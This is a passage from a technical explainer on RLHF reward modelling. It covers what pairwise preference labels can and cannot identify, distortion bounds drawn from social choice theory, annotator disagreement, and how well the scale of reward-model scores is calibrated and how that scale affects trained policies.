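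Multiplying is different. If we triple the scores on the second prompt, the totals become 2 and 3, and the second policy wins. Yet nothing has changed within either prompt, where the better answer is still better and every gamble between answers gets the same verdict as before. Whitfill and Slocum proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x)

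where a is a positive number. The offset b can depend on the prompt x, but the scale a cannot. Changing a for all prompts at once does not affect the ranking, although in RLHF it has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Unfortunately, binary choices leave the scale of each prompt open unless we assume that judgments are equally noisy on all of them. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) let the amount of noise vary by prompt:

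P(A chosen over B) = σ((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / q(x))

Here q(x) is the noise on prompt x. Doubling both the reward gap and the noise leaves the probability unchanged, so the choices identify only the ratio between them. Suppose the gap and the noise are both 4 on a medical question, where annotators struggle to judge the answers, and both 1 on a spelling question. Annotators pick the better answer 73% of the time on both questions. A standard Bradley-Terry model, which assumes the same noise everywhere, assigns both a gap of 1 and treats the two improvements as equally valuable.

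Information in fixed units of reward could separate the gap from the noise. In the model of Khorasani and colleagues, the log-odds that A seems better than B by more than a fixed amount m are

(gap − m) / q

If we knew these log-odds for two values of m, we could subtract one from the other to cancel the gap. This would leave the difference between the two values of m divided by q, so we could calculate q and then the gap. Khorasani and colleagues proved a general condition for when known margins are enough to recover both. A single comparison between two answers is never enough, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair of answers. Annotators' strength labels, such as "slightly better", don't directly supply these log-odds either. So Khorasani and colleagues fit one function that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, and they don't claim that it recovers the true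 noise.

### When people miss what matters

Noise can also differ between pairs of answers to the same prompt. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes two reasons why people might split evenly between two answers. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to notice, such as avoiding a subtle error. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a reward gap near zero. Xing's model separates them:

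log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The values are those the person would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much of the difference in value affects the choice, and the default covers influences such as the order or format of the answers. If there is no default and attention is the same for every pair, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with a different unit. If attention varies between pairs, there may be no set of scores that fits the choices.

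Such scores can exist only if, for any three answers, the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to zero. This is because each log-odds would be a difference between two scores, so every score would be added once and subtracted once. The three outcomes in the table meet this condition, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. Xing proved that Bradley-Terry scores exactly fit a connected set of comparisons if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, however long.

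Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. After Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). So one score per model does not quite fit these votes. Inattention may not be the cause, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles.

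Passing the test would not show that the scores measure value. For example, if people consistently like concise answers, Bradley-Terry scores can fit their choices perfectly while mixing this liking with the considered value of the answers.

When the test fails, developers can still fit the model, but the results may be badly wrong. Xing gives an example in which A, B and C have considered values of 2, 1 and 0. People pay close attention to the difference between B and C, perhaps because C has a flaw that is obvious next to B, and much less attention to the other two differences. In one version, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority chooses the option with the higher considered value in every pair.

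If each pair appears equally often, the fitted scores are nevertheless about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model matches each answer's expected number of wins to its actual number. For every 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times and B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. B's frequent wins over C therefore push its score above A's, although A is better and wins most of their direct comparisons. More votes of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

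A more flexible model can't recover the considered values from these choices alone. Xing showed that if defaults can differ from pair to pair, any values fit the data, because the defaults can account for whatever the values don't explain. Ruling out defaults helps only a little if attention can still vary freely. Any values that agree with the majority on every pair will still fit, because we can divide the log-odds by the difference in value to get the level of attention required. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 would then fit the table's choice rates as well as 0, 2.9 and 3, and even unlimited noisy choices would reveal only the order.

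## What is lost when a system is trained on rankings alone?

Whitfill and Slocum proved that if each label shows only which of two answers is better, no training method can always find the model a developer would like best. Their proof uses two models and two prompts.

### Two developers with the same data

Suppose only two models are available, and their answers differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical prompt, and the second gives the better answer to a spelling prompt. Two developers, Ana and Ben, agree on which answer to each prompt is better. But Ana cares more about the medical prompt, so she wants the first model, while Ben cares more about the spelling prompt and wants the second.

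If Ana and Ben each label pairs of answers, they produce the same data. A training method that receives nothing else must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model. More labels don't help, because Ana and Ben agree on those too. In the proof, they also agree on every gamble between answers to the same prompt, and differ only in how much one prompt matters to them compared with the other.

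The theorem assumes that each pair has one label and that this label always favours the better answer. If Ana and Ben sometimes made mistakes, we could use repeated labels to find the difference between them, provided we knew the link function.

The proof also relies on a limited choice of models. If a third model gave the better answer to both prompts, Ana and Ben would both choose it, and the rankings would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum assume that such a model may not be available, because training keeps a model close to its starting point and its parameters can't represent every combination of answers. The result doesn't depend on disagreement between annotators, since the aim is to satisfy one developer at a time.

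### Strategies as candidates in an election

The theorem shows that a training method must sometimes choose the wrong model, but not how much worse that model is. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of such losses in 2006, for elections in which voters rank the candidates. Distortion is the largest possible value of

best achievable average utility / average utility achieved

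A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the utility they could have had. This ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale, so the results below assume that utilities are never negative and that zero means no value.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, apply the idea to language models. They assume that a model has already learned a fixed set of strategies for answering, and that further training changes only which strategy it uses for which prompt. Prompts then correspond to voters and strategies to candidates. Because the model can't recognize every prompt, it sorts them into a limited number of categories and treats all prompts in a category the same way. Training therefore resembles drawing electoral districts and choosing a winner for each.

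Their simplest example has three prompts that the model can't tell apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. Here is a version with numbers filled in. Two of the prompts are easy and one is hard:

| Strategy | Easy prompt | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Total utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Check every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
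| Use a specialized method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Direct answering gets two points on each easy prompt and none on the hard one, so it wins with four points. Checking every step has the highest total utility, but it comes second on every prompt and gets three points. Standard RLHF also ranks direct answering first if annotators compare every pair equally often, because the Bradley-Terry model then ranks options by their share of wins.

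No voting rule that uses only rankings can solve this problem. Suppose checking every step were worth only 0.1 on each prompt. The rankings would be the same, but direct answering would now be the best strategy, with a total value of 2 compared with 0.3 for checking every step. The rule would have to pick the same winner in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

### How large the loss can be

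Zhao and colleagues proved that, for any starting model and training method, some utilities produce distortion at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of every pair of strategies on every prompt. The proof assumes only that there are far more prompts than strategies or categories.

To see why, suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally common groups of prompts, which the model can't tell apart. Strategy 1 works best on group 1, strategy 2 on group 2, and so on up to 10. Training on the rankings produces some mixture of strategies, and at least one of these ten must make up a tenth of the mixture or less. Say it is strategy 7. The rankings don't rule out that strategy 7 is worth 1 on group 7, where everything else is worth almost nothing, and that all strategies are worth about 0.01 on the other groups.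 In that case, always using strategy 7 would give an average utility of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

while the mixture gives at most about

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

The best policy is therefore 5.7 times as good as the one training produced. The same reasoning gives a factor of about 51 with 10,000 strategies and 100 groups. To extend this to models that can sort prompts into categories, Zhao and colleagues show that the prompts can always be grouped so that no sorting available to the model separates the groups well.

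It isn't clear how many strategies a real model has, or whether two slightly different ways of answering should count as one. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming utility is a weighted sum of a candidate's features. The bounds can then depend on the number of features, and adding a duplicate candidate doesn't make them worse.

Noisy choices can reveal strength of preference if we know the link function, but Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can verify it in practice. They also argue that some forms of noise don't reveal strength even when the link function is known, and they prove this for the rule under which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility. Suppose two answers are worth 0.9 and 0.1 on a medical prompt, and 0.009 and 0.001 on a spelling prompt. Under this rule, people choose the better answer 90% of the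 time on both prompts, although a hundred times as much is at stake on the medical one. Under the logistic link with equal noise, the choice rates would differ.

With proportional choice, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies, rather than to its square root. The difference comes from the assumptions about utilities, not from noise in the choices destroying information. The square-root bound holds even if the utilities of all strategies add up to 1 on every prompt, while the bound for proportional choice lets some prompts matter far more than others.

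A modest amount of cardinal data can remove most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues about elections in which we can ask voters for the utility of particular candidates as well as their rankings. If the number of utility questions per voter grows with the squared logarithm of the number of candidates, some voting rule keeps distortion below a fixed limit however many candidates there are. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the squared logarithm by only four, compared with ten for the square root of the number of candidates. In the analogy with language models, a voter is a prompt, so annotators would have to answer several utility questions about every prompt. The theorem also assumes that their answers are accurate and all use the same scale.

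### A test with backtracking

Zhao and colleagues suggest that RLHF discourages careful reasoning for the same reason that checking every step loses under the Borda count. A model that backtracks, or stops to reconsider earlier steps, wastes time on easy problems but can correct mistakes on hard ones. They examined the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to ten problems and found that most of its backtracking served no purpose. This fits their assumption that a model can't predict when it will need to backtrack.

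They then tested whether an annotator would penalize backtracking. They took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, LiveBench and MATH, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question ten times. From the correct answers to a question, they picked one with backtracking and one without. A stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, played the annotator. It received either instructions like those for InstructGPT's contractors or a brief request to choose the better answer. The table gives the share of choices for the answer without backtracking, followed by the share for the one with it:

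| Backtracking answer in the pair | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest available | Standard | 52% to 41% | 78% to 22% |
| Longest available | Brief | 70% to 30% | 94% to 6% |
| Shortest available | Standard | 56% to 44% | 72% to 28% |
| Shortest available | Brief | 70% to 30% | 78% to 22% |

The simulated annotator favoured the direct answer in every row, even when the researchers used the shortest backtracking answer to reduce the difference in length. But the samples were small. Judging from the percentages, only about 27 pairs from LiveBench and 18 from MATH were usable. If so, the narrower LiveBench margins could easily be due to chance.

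The test also covers only part of the argument. Both answers in each pair were correct, so it left out cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. An annotator would presumably prefer backtracking in those cases. When both answers are correct, it is reasonable to prefer the more direct one. To show that rankings lead to the wrong strategy, we would also need to know how often backtracking corrects a wrong answer and how much that is worth compared with the wasted time. The annotator was also a language model, and people might choose differently.

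### When people disagree

The losses described so far come from weighing prompts against each other, and they would occur even if all annotators had the same preferences. Pooling the choices of annotators who disagree causes a further loss.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for it. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, losing 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grants is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving them out. A reward model trained on these comparisons will score mentioning the grants below omitting them.

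Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry scores put the options in the order of their Borda counts. An option's Borda count depends on how many alternatives each person ranks below it, not on how strongly they prefer it. This protects the majority from a few people with extreme preferences, but it also gives no extra weight to people who have much more at stake.

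The scores do rank options in the same order as their average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, provided this distribution isn't too unusual. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because opinions about the grants vary much more than opinions about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from the comparisons.

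Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in real data. Anthropic had collected one set of comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful answer, and another in which they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on these sets and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness data alone scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of these prompts, while the model trained on both sets did so for 25%. They then trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, with a wider range where the labels conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the 25% figure to 13%. The range shows where annotators were applying different standards, but not how much either standard matters.

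In these proofs, each person always picks the option they prefer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead assume that each person makes mistakes according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(k × (u(A) − u(B)))

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and k is the same for everyone. If someone chooses their worst option over their best 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. With enough comparisons from one person, we could recover that person's utilities. But if each person makes only one comparison, every training method has a worst-case distortion of at least

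(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.34 when k is 4.6.

The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens out. Suppose 19% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority chooses A 99% of the time, which is 49 percentage points above an even split. Members of the majority reject A 61% of the time, or 11 points above an even split, although their preference is only a tenth as strong. These effects cancel, so A and every other option each win half of their comparisons. A's average utility is 0.19 and the others' is 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest, so a training method choosing among many options can do no better than guess.

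Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, achieves the best possible bound on distortion. They consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. If each person's choices were free of noise, the distortion of any rule that always picks a single winner would grow at least as fast as the square of the number of options, and the Borda count's distortion would be infinite.

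RLHF does worse than Nash learning. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its worst-case distortion is above 2.34 and at most 5.5 when k is 4.6. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with k when annotators mostly see comparisons with an option that the original model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of others, but the penalty keeps the policy from using that option, so the policy has to choose between options that the reward model may have ranked in the wrong order. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

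Gölz and colleagues make people's utilities comparable by giving everyone the same k, so that people who care more choose more consistently. If some people choose more consistently only because they are careful, their utilities will look larger than they are.

### When order is enough

Some uses of a reward model require only that it rank answers correctly. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Choosing a better answer to one prompt doesn't change the answers to other prompts, so there is no trade-off between prompts. Similarly, if training can improve the answers to every prompt at once, Ana and Ben want the same model.

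In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers in the same order as the true reward, which they call order consistency. In their view, developers ask too much when they also require the model to predict how often people choose each answer. Dropping that requirement allows a simpler method, in which an ordinary classifier looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

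One experiment compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models by using each to pick the best of 500 answers, with existing reward models as simulated annotators. The classifiers generally did better, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. So a method can choose good answers without modelling the gaps between them. But this doesn't extend to reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the size of each gap affects how far the policy moves.

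Sun and colleagues also question comparing only answers to the same prompt. Two answers from the same model are often about equally good, which makes mistakes likely. In one calculation, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly, and 78% if the spread in quality doubles. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and Sun and colleagues proved that comparing them makes labels more accurate on average under fairly general conditions. In their experiments, comparing across prompts also produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar.

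Such comparisons could sometimes settle the dispute between Ana and Ben. Suppose Ana ranks the good medical answer first, then the good spelling answer, the bad spelling answer and the bad medical answer. Both spelling answers lie between the two medical ones, so the medical improvement must be larger. If she ranks the bad medical answer above the bad spelling answer instead, the two pairs overlap, and we can't tell from the order which improvement is larger.

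This requires people to judge answers to different prompts by the same standard. Someone who compares a good poem with a mediocre answer about tax may judge each against what they expect from that kind of writing, in which case the ranking is poor evidence of how much is at stake. This problem did not arise in the experiments because the simulated annotators scored every answer on a single scale.

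The lower bounds on distortion don't measure how much developers typically lose, because the proofs use the least favourable utilities possible. In the example with 100 strategies, group 7 is assigned so much importance only because training happened to neglect it. Losses should be smaller if prompts matter about equally, or if the best strategy for important prompts also works well for the rest. When Whitfill and Slocum had people choose between pairs of models that differed on three prompts, training on rankings alone favoured the model people chose in 83% of cases.

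## Does the scale of a trained reward model track how much people care?

Every reward model scores answers numerically, so the gaps between scores have a size even if the training data contain only rankings. These gaps can accurately predict how often people choose each answer and still be a poor measure of how much the choice matters to them.

Suppose 98% of annotators choose a cooking answer over an identical one with an obvious spelling mistake. Another 98% choose a medical answer that recommends a safe dose over one that differs only in recommending a dangerous dose. The log-odds of 98% are 3.9, so a reward model that gives both pairs a reward gap of 3.9 is perfectly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. But if the gaps measured how much people care, the medical one should be many times larger. A reward model that made it a hundred times larger,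 at 390, would predict that nobody ever picks the dangerous dose, and would be slightly less well calibrated.

Even ideal training only calibrates a reward model's scores to the probability that people choose one answer over another. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true scores, the optimal score gap between two answers is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. In practice, training often doesn't reach this optimum.

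### What sets the size of a gap

Since most pairs have only one label, a reward model can learn a probability such as 80% only by treating similar comparisons alike. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which one answer is concise and the other is long-winded, and annotators chose the concise answer in 80 of them. If the reward model cannot predict the 20 exceptions, the loss is lowest when all 100 pairs have a gap of log(80/20), or about 1.4. If it can use details, even accidental ones, to distinguish the exceptions, it can fit all 100 labels and make every gap larger. The gap therefore depends on how flexible the reward model is and on which comparisons it treats as similar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the training data does not fully determine the scores of answers unlike any it contains.

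Once a reward model fits every label, scaling up its scores always reduces the loss, so no finite set of scores minimizes it. If every chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the average loss is 0.127. Doubling all the scores reduces it to 0.018, and doubling them again reduces it to 0.0003. The scores grow even though the annotators are no more certain and care no more than before.

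The gap grows more slowly as it widens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that each pair influences training in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 50% at a gap of 0, 12% at a gap of 2 and 2% at a gap of 4. If training could adjust a large gap directly, training ten times as long would add only about 2.3 to it. But the gap would keep growing until developers stopped training, unless they added a penalty for large scores, a form of regularization. For a single pair with the right answer ahead, a penalty of 0.005 × gap² stops the growth at a gap of 3.4, and a penalty one tenth as large stops it at 5.2.

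Developers usually choose training settings for accuracy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models, varying the number of passes over the data from one to three and the learning rate by a factor of 20. One pass is common practice, but eight of the eighteen best models they list had two. They ranked the models mostly by how often the correct answer got the highest score, which depends only on the order of the scores. This gives no reason to think that the gaps between scores measure anything better after two passes than after one.

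The way developers collect comparisons also affects the scale. Suppose they draw N answers from a language model, have a flawless judge pick the best, and pair it with another random answer from the same model, which they label as rejected. With unlimited data, the fitted gap between an answer better than 80% of the model's output and one better than 40% is

(N − 1) × log(0.8 / 0.4)

The reward gap between the two answers is 0.7 when N is 2 and 4.9 when N is 8, although neither the answers nor the judge's opinion of them has changed. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that gaps grow linearly with N in data of this general kind, and that they grow faster when more of the language model's answers fall between the two in quality. So a gap may be large because the language model often produces answers of in-between quality, rather than because anyone cares much about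 the difference.

When several people judge the same pair, alignment datasets typically keep only the majority label, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. This discards how the votes split. If seven out of ten annotators choose A over B, training on all ten votes gives the lowest loss when A's reward exceeds B's by log(7/3), or about 0.85. Training on the majority label treats A as the winner every time, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) confirmed that reward models trained on vote shares have smaller gaps than those trained on binary labels. Binary labels also tended to worsen calibration, even where they made the reward model moderately more accurate.

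Some developers change the loss so that the gap between scores can vary with the quality of the answers. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the standard loss for treating all pairs the same, however far apart the answers are. Its reward model scores dialogue by fictional characters, and its loss requires a larger gap when the same model, used as a text generator, assigns the chosen reply a much higher probability than the rejected one. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in ranking replies, which is good evidence that the method helps with order. But the required gap comes from the model's own probabilities, so it contains no new information about how strongly the annotators felt.

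### How well calibrated are reward models?

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Most prompts in this benchmark have four answers, only one of which is correct. To get probabilities from the scores, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

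P(answer 1 is best) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

Their appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, presumably as shorthand, since that version would give meaningless results for negative scores. They sorted the predictions for all answers into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

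Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, although the two rankings did not match perfectly. The relationship was strongest for prompts about safety and prompts that test whether an answer stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in these last two areas can make an entire answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

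A low calibration error doesn't by itself show that a reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones. A model that gave all four answers the same score would predict a 25% chance of being correct for each. Exactly 25% of the answers are correct, so its calibration error would be zero.

RewardBench 2's labels also limit what this test can establish, because they record which answer is correct, not how many people preferred it. Two language models had to agree on whether answers to factual questions were accurate. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions. The researchers used written criteria and human annotation for safety prompts.

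One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and an answer is wrong if it leaves out an emoji. Another prompt asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and an answer is wrong if it gives the instructions, which could lead to infections and scarring. A reward model that assigns 95% probability to the correct answer for each prompt, and is right 95% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. If the wrong answers to each prompt have equal scores, the correct answer scores 4.0 higher than each wrong answer in both cases.

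RewardBench 2 has a separate test that uses the distances between scores. It has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the test result depends on whether every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and the rest depends on whether the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 2. The lowest correct answer beats the wrong one by 2, while the correct answers differ by only 1, so the reward model passes both parts. If "red" gets 8 instead, the order is still right, but the correct answers now differ by 4, so the reward model fails the second part. Multiplying all its scores by ten would change neither result, so the second part depends on the ratio of the gaps.

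Results on this test depended heavily on the training data. Reward models that Malik and colleagues built on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 out of 100 when trained on one set of preference data, 56.0 on another and 87.6 on both. The average over the whole benchmark rose much less, from about 64 to 73. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better spacing, because the score also includes accuracy. The test is also a weak measure of how strongly people care. People should mind a wrong color more than hearing "red" instead of "green", but the test doesn't specify how much more, or compare a wrong color with a wrong dose.

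Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations, rather than on pairs of answers. A language model classified each user's reaction to the previous answer. Filtering left about 186,000 examples in four categories, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model predicts the probability of each category, and its score is the average category number, weighted by those probabilities.

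To test calibration, Peng and colleagues used pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench, that have a designated better answer. They converted each score difference into a probability with

confidence = σ(a × difference + b)

They chose a and b to fit half of the pairs, then measured the calibration error on the other half. It was 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model. WildReward was also more accurate when the score difference was larger. It picked the better answer in 77–78% of all these pairs, but in 87% of those with a score difference above 0.2, which make up about half.

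This is good evidence that WildReward's gaps indicate how likely it is to be right. But the rescaling removes any information about the original unit. If all of WildReward's gaps had been ten times as large, the best value of a would have been a tenth as large, and the calibration error would have been the same. The unit of WildReward's scores is also partly a convention. Its training doesn't assume that the four categories are evenly spaced, but averaging the category numbers does, so a move from explicit rejection to a correction of an error counts as much as a move from continued interest to explicit satisfaction.

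Peng and colleagues also checked whether scores are comparable between prompts, using 948 other conversations with positive or negative reactions. WildReward was better than several conventional reward models at scoring answers that pleased users above answers to different prompts that displeased them. This matters because comparing answers to the same prompt leaves that prompt's zero point arbitrary. However, their measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't test the distances between them.

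### When annotators disagree

If several people judge the same pair of answers, we can compare the gap in reward with how they voted. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for two datasets. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs with only slight preferences. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as how long or technical an answer should be, or how to interpret a vague request, and few looked like simple mistakes.

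Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. The HelpSteer2 annotators had rated each answer from 1 to 5, so one reward model learned to predict the ratings directly, and its gaps are in rating points:

| HelpSteer2 pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Annotators disagreed | 1.22 |
| Annotators disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
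| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

The average score gap for pairs that sharply divided people was 85% of the gap for pairs they agreed on. These averages are somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues always subtracted the lower score from the higher one, so random errors can't cancel out. But this applies to all four rows and doesn't explain why the gap was larger for sharp disagreements than for disagreements in general.

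Training Bradley-Terry models on every vote instead of the majority label didn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, the average probability for the higher-scoring answer fell from 79% to 67% for pairs people agreed on, and from 66% to 58% for ties. Both fell by roughly half in log-odds, so using every vote mainly shrank the whole scale. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that give each answer a range of scores. These models were better at distinguishing pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

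Instead of a single reward function, Halpern and colleagues use several weighted ones, an approach they call pairwise calibration. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They proved that a small number of functions is enough. With k functions of equal weight, the average squared error can be as low as 1/(4k), or about 0.03 for eight functions.

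The experiments trained up to eight reward functions on each of four datasets, one of which had simulated annotators. Groups of two to four already had a lower error than any single reward function that always votes for its higher-scoring answer. On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, such a function predicts either 100% or 0%, so its squared error is at least 0.09. Three equally weighted functions can predict 67%, with an error of about 0.001. This comparison doesn't rule out that a single Bradley-Terry model could be well calibrated, because it can predict 70% by scoring the two answers 0.85 apart.

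Pairwise calibration is an improvement for developers who want to represent disagreement, but it doesn't take into account how far apart the rewards for two options are. Ten reward functions, seven of which score A above B, match a 70–30 split perfectly whether the minority desperately needs B or hardly cares. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same vote shares, so the reward functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people.

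### How the scale affects the finished system

Under a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(gap / β). Suppose the better answer is ahead by 1 on one prompt and by 2 on another. The table shows what happens to the odds of giving the better answer if the reward model exaggerates one or both gaps:

| Gaps | β | Odds on the first prompt | Odds on the second prompt |
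|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | × 2.7 | × 7.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | × 7.4 | × 55 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | × 2.7 | × 7.4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | × 2.7 | × 55 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | × 1.6 | × 7.4 |

If training doubles both gaps, developers can undo the effect by doubling β. They can do this without knowing that the scale has changed, by trying several values of β and keeping the one that works best. But if training doubles only the second gap, no single value of β restores the original policy, because β would have to stay at 1 for the first prompt and rise to 2 for the second.

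Suppose the original model gives the better answer half the time on both prompts. With the original gaps of 1 and 2 and β at 1, the trained policy gives it 73% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second. With gaps of 1 and 4, a developer who raises β to 2 to restore 88% on the second prompt gets only 62% on the first. If the first prompt is about medicine and the second is about spelling, the system becomes less reliable on medicine because spelling mistakes were easy for the reward model to detect.

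Training probably stretches some reward gaps more than others. A reward model can keep widening the gap for pairs it has learned to classify, while conflicting labels limit the gap for other pairs. Majority labels add to this unevenness because they record a 6–4 vote the same way as a 10–0 vote.

The formula describes a policy that has reached the exact optimum and can treat every prompt separately, and real policies do neither. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 when they used 17 of their reward models in reinforcement learning. At the exact optimum, even a gap of 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by 7.4, and a gap of 1 would multiply them by almost 500 million. Almost any clear difference would be decisive, so the order of the scores would matter far more than the size of the gaps. But training stops long before the policy reaches that optimum, and a change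 that helps with one prompt can hurt another. During training, prompts with larger gaps have more influence on how the policy changes.

Some evidence suggests that a reward model's usefulness depends on more than how it orders answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers, which requires only a ranking. Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87, but predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some top-scoring ones produced poor policies. Malik and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Noam Razin and colleagues that how well a policy learns from a reward model depends on the spread of the rewards it assigns as well as its accuracy.

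This doesn't show that badly spaced scores caused the poor results. Malik and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between the policy and the reward model, which had started from different language models or learned from different prompts. They also tried a β of 0.0325, which has the same effect on the best policy as making every gap between scores about 1.5 times larger, and the results were still poor. If the spacing was the cause, a moderate uniform change of scale wasn't enough to fix it.

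### Why calibration can't check large gaps

Calibration is most useful for pairs on which people are divided. If annotators choose one answer 60% of the time and the reward model scores it 3 points above the other, the model predicts that they will choose it 95% of the time, and a calibration test with enough votes will easily detect the error. Under the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, the 3-point difference is also wrong as a measure of value, since it should be 0.4.

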